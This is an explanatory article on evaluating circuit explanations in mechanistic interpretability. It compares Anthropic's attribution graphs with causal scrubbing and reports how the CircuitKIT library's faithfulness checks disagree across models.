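Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, explains one prompt at a time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. It uses a large set of features that people can try to label, with few active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how strongly each active feature directly influences each later one. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and influences as edges.

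According to the review, transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so a graph may cover just part of the mechanism, and the graphs are too large to read until researchers prune them and group similar features together. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the heads attended where they did.

Anthropic's main check is to intervene on the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they replaced them with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is expected to change the answer, like many of the Stanford group's interchange interventions and unlike the swaps in causal scrubbing.

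Anthropic also scores each graph as a whole. A graph has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and the scores measure how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than through errors. The scores do not test whether the features are labeled correctly, so a graph could score well even if researchers had misunderstood its features.

No step in Anthropic's method tests the whole labelled explanation at once, as causal scrubbing did. In the Dallas case, such a test would make three kinds of replacement in a single run. The Texas features would take their values from a prompt about Houston, each of the other labelled groups would take its values from a prompt that matches on its own label, and everything left out of the explanation would take its values from unrelated prompts. If the labels were right and the graph complete, the model should still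 answer "Austin". Anthropic's interventions change one or a few groups of features at a time, so they can show that a group matters, but not how much of the answer the whole explanation accounts for.

### Recommended more than used

In their review, Barez and colleagues call causal scrubbing and interchange interventions "popular approaches" to checking whether a circuit causes a behaviour. For causal scrubbing, "popular" seems hard to justify, given how few runs have been published. The review's evaluation framework has five dimensions: whether a method identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour they explain, whether the result is stable, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. Its suggested tests include ablation, activation and path patching, and interchange interventions, but not causal scrubbing.

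The same gap between mentioning the method and running it appears in the other recent work.

| Work | Treatment of causal scrubbing | Tests that the work itself uses |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Cited as a source for inserting activations from an altered prompt | Five statistical tests of a set of edges |
| Geng and colleagues | Absent from the references | Faithfulness under resampling, means and zeros |
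| Asiaee | Listed as a method that certificates could cover | Swapping units and restoring heads |
| Barez and colleagues | Called popular | A framework without it |

Software is more direct evidence of what researchers do. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs that combines 13 discovery algorithms with a standard set of checks. The six core checks cover a circuit's performance when other parts of the model receive corrupted activations, its performance when they receive zeros or averages, stability across samples of data, robustness to rewording, comparison with random circuits, and transfer to a related task. Causal scrubbing is not among them, and it would be difficult to add because CircuitKIT stores a circuit as a list of components with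 importance scores, which has no place for a claim about what any component computes.

The checks often disagree. Across six language models and two tasks, the library's default method found circuits that scored between 0.91 and 1.00 with corrupted activations, but between 0.24 and 1.00 with zeros. These circuits were also large. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit kept 371 of 528 components, so unsurprisingly most of the behaviour survived.

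Seth and colleagues also ran the sort of practical comparison that Shlegeris had called for in his retrospective. They removed 30% of the components from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing them with each of ten methods in turn, and measured how well the model still answered yes-or-no questions. The more faithful a method's circuit was under patching, the worse the pruned model tended to do, with a correlation of −0.78. That figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the team warned against generalising from it. They also found that fine-tuning only the parameters that a circuit marked as important did no better, over 16 combinations of method and model, than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size.
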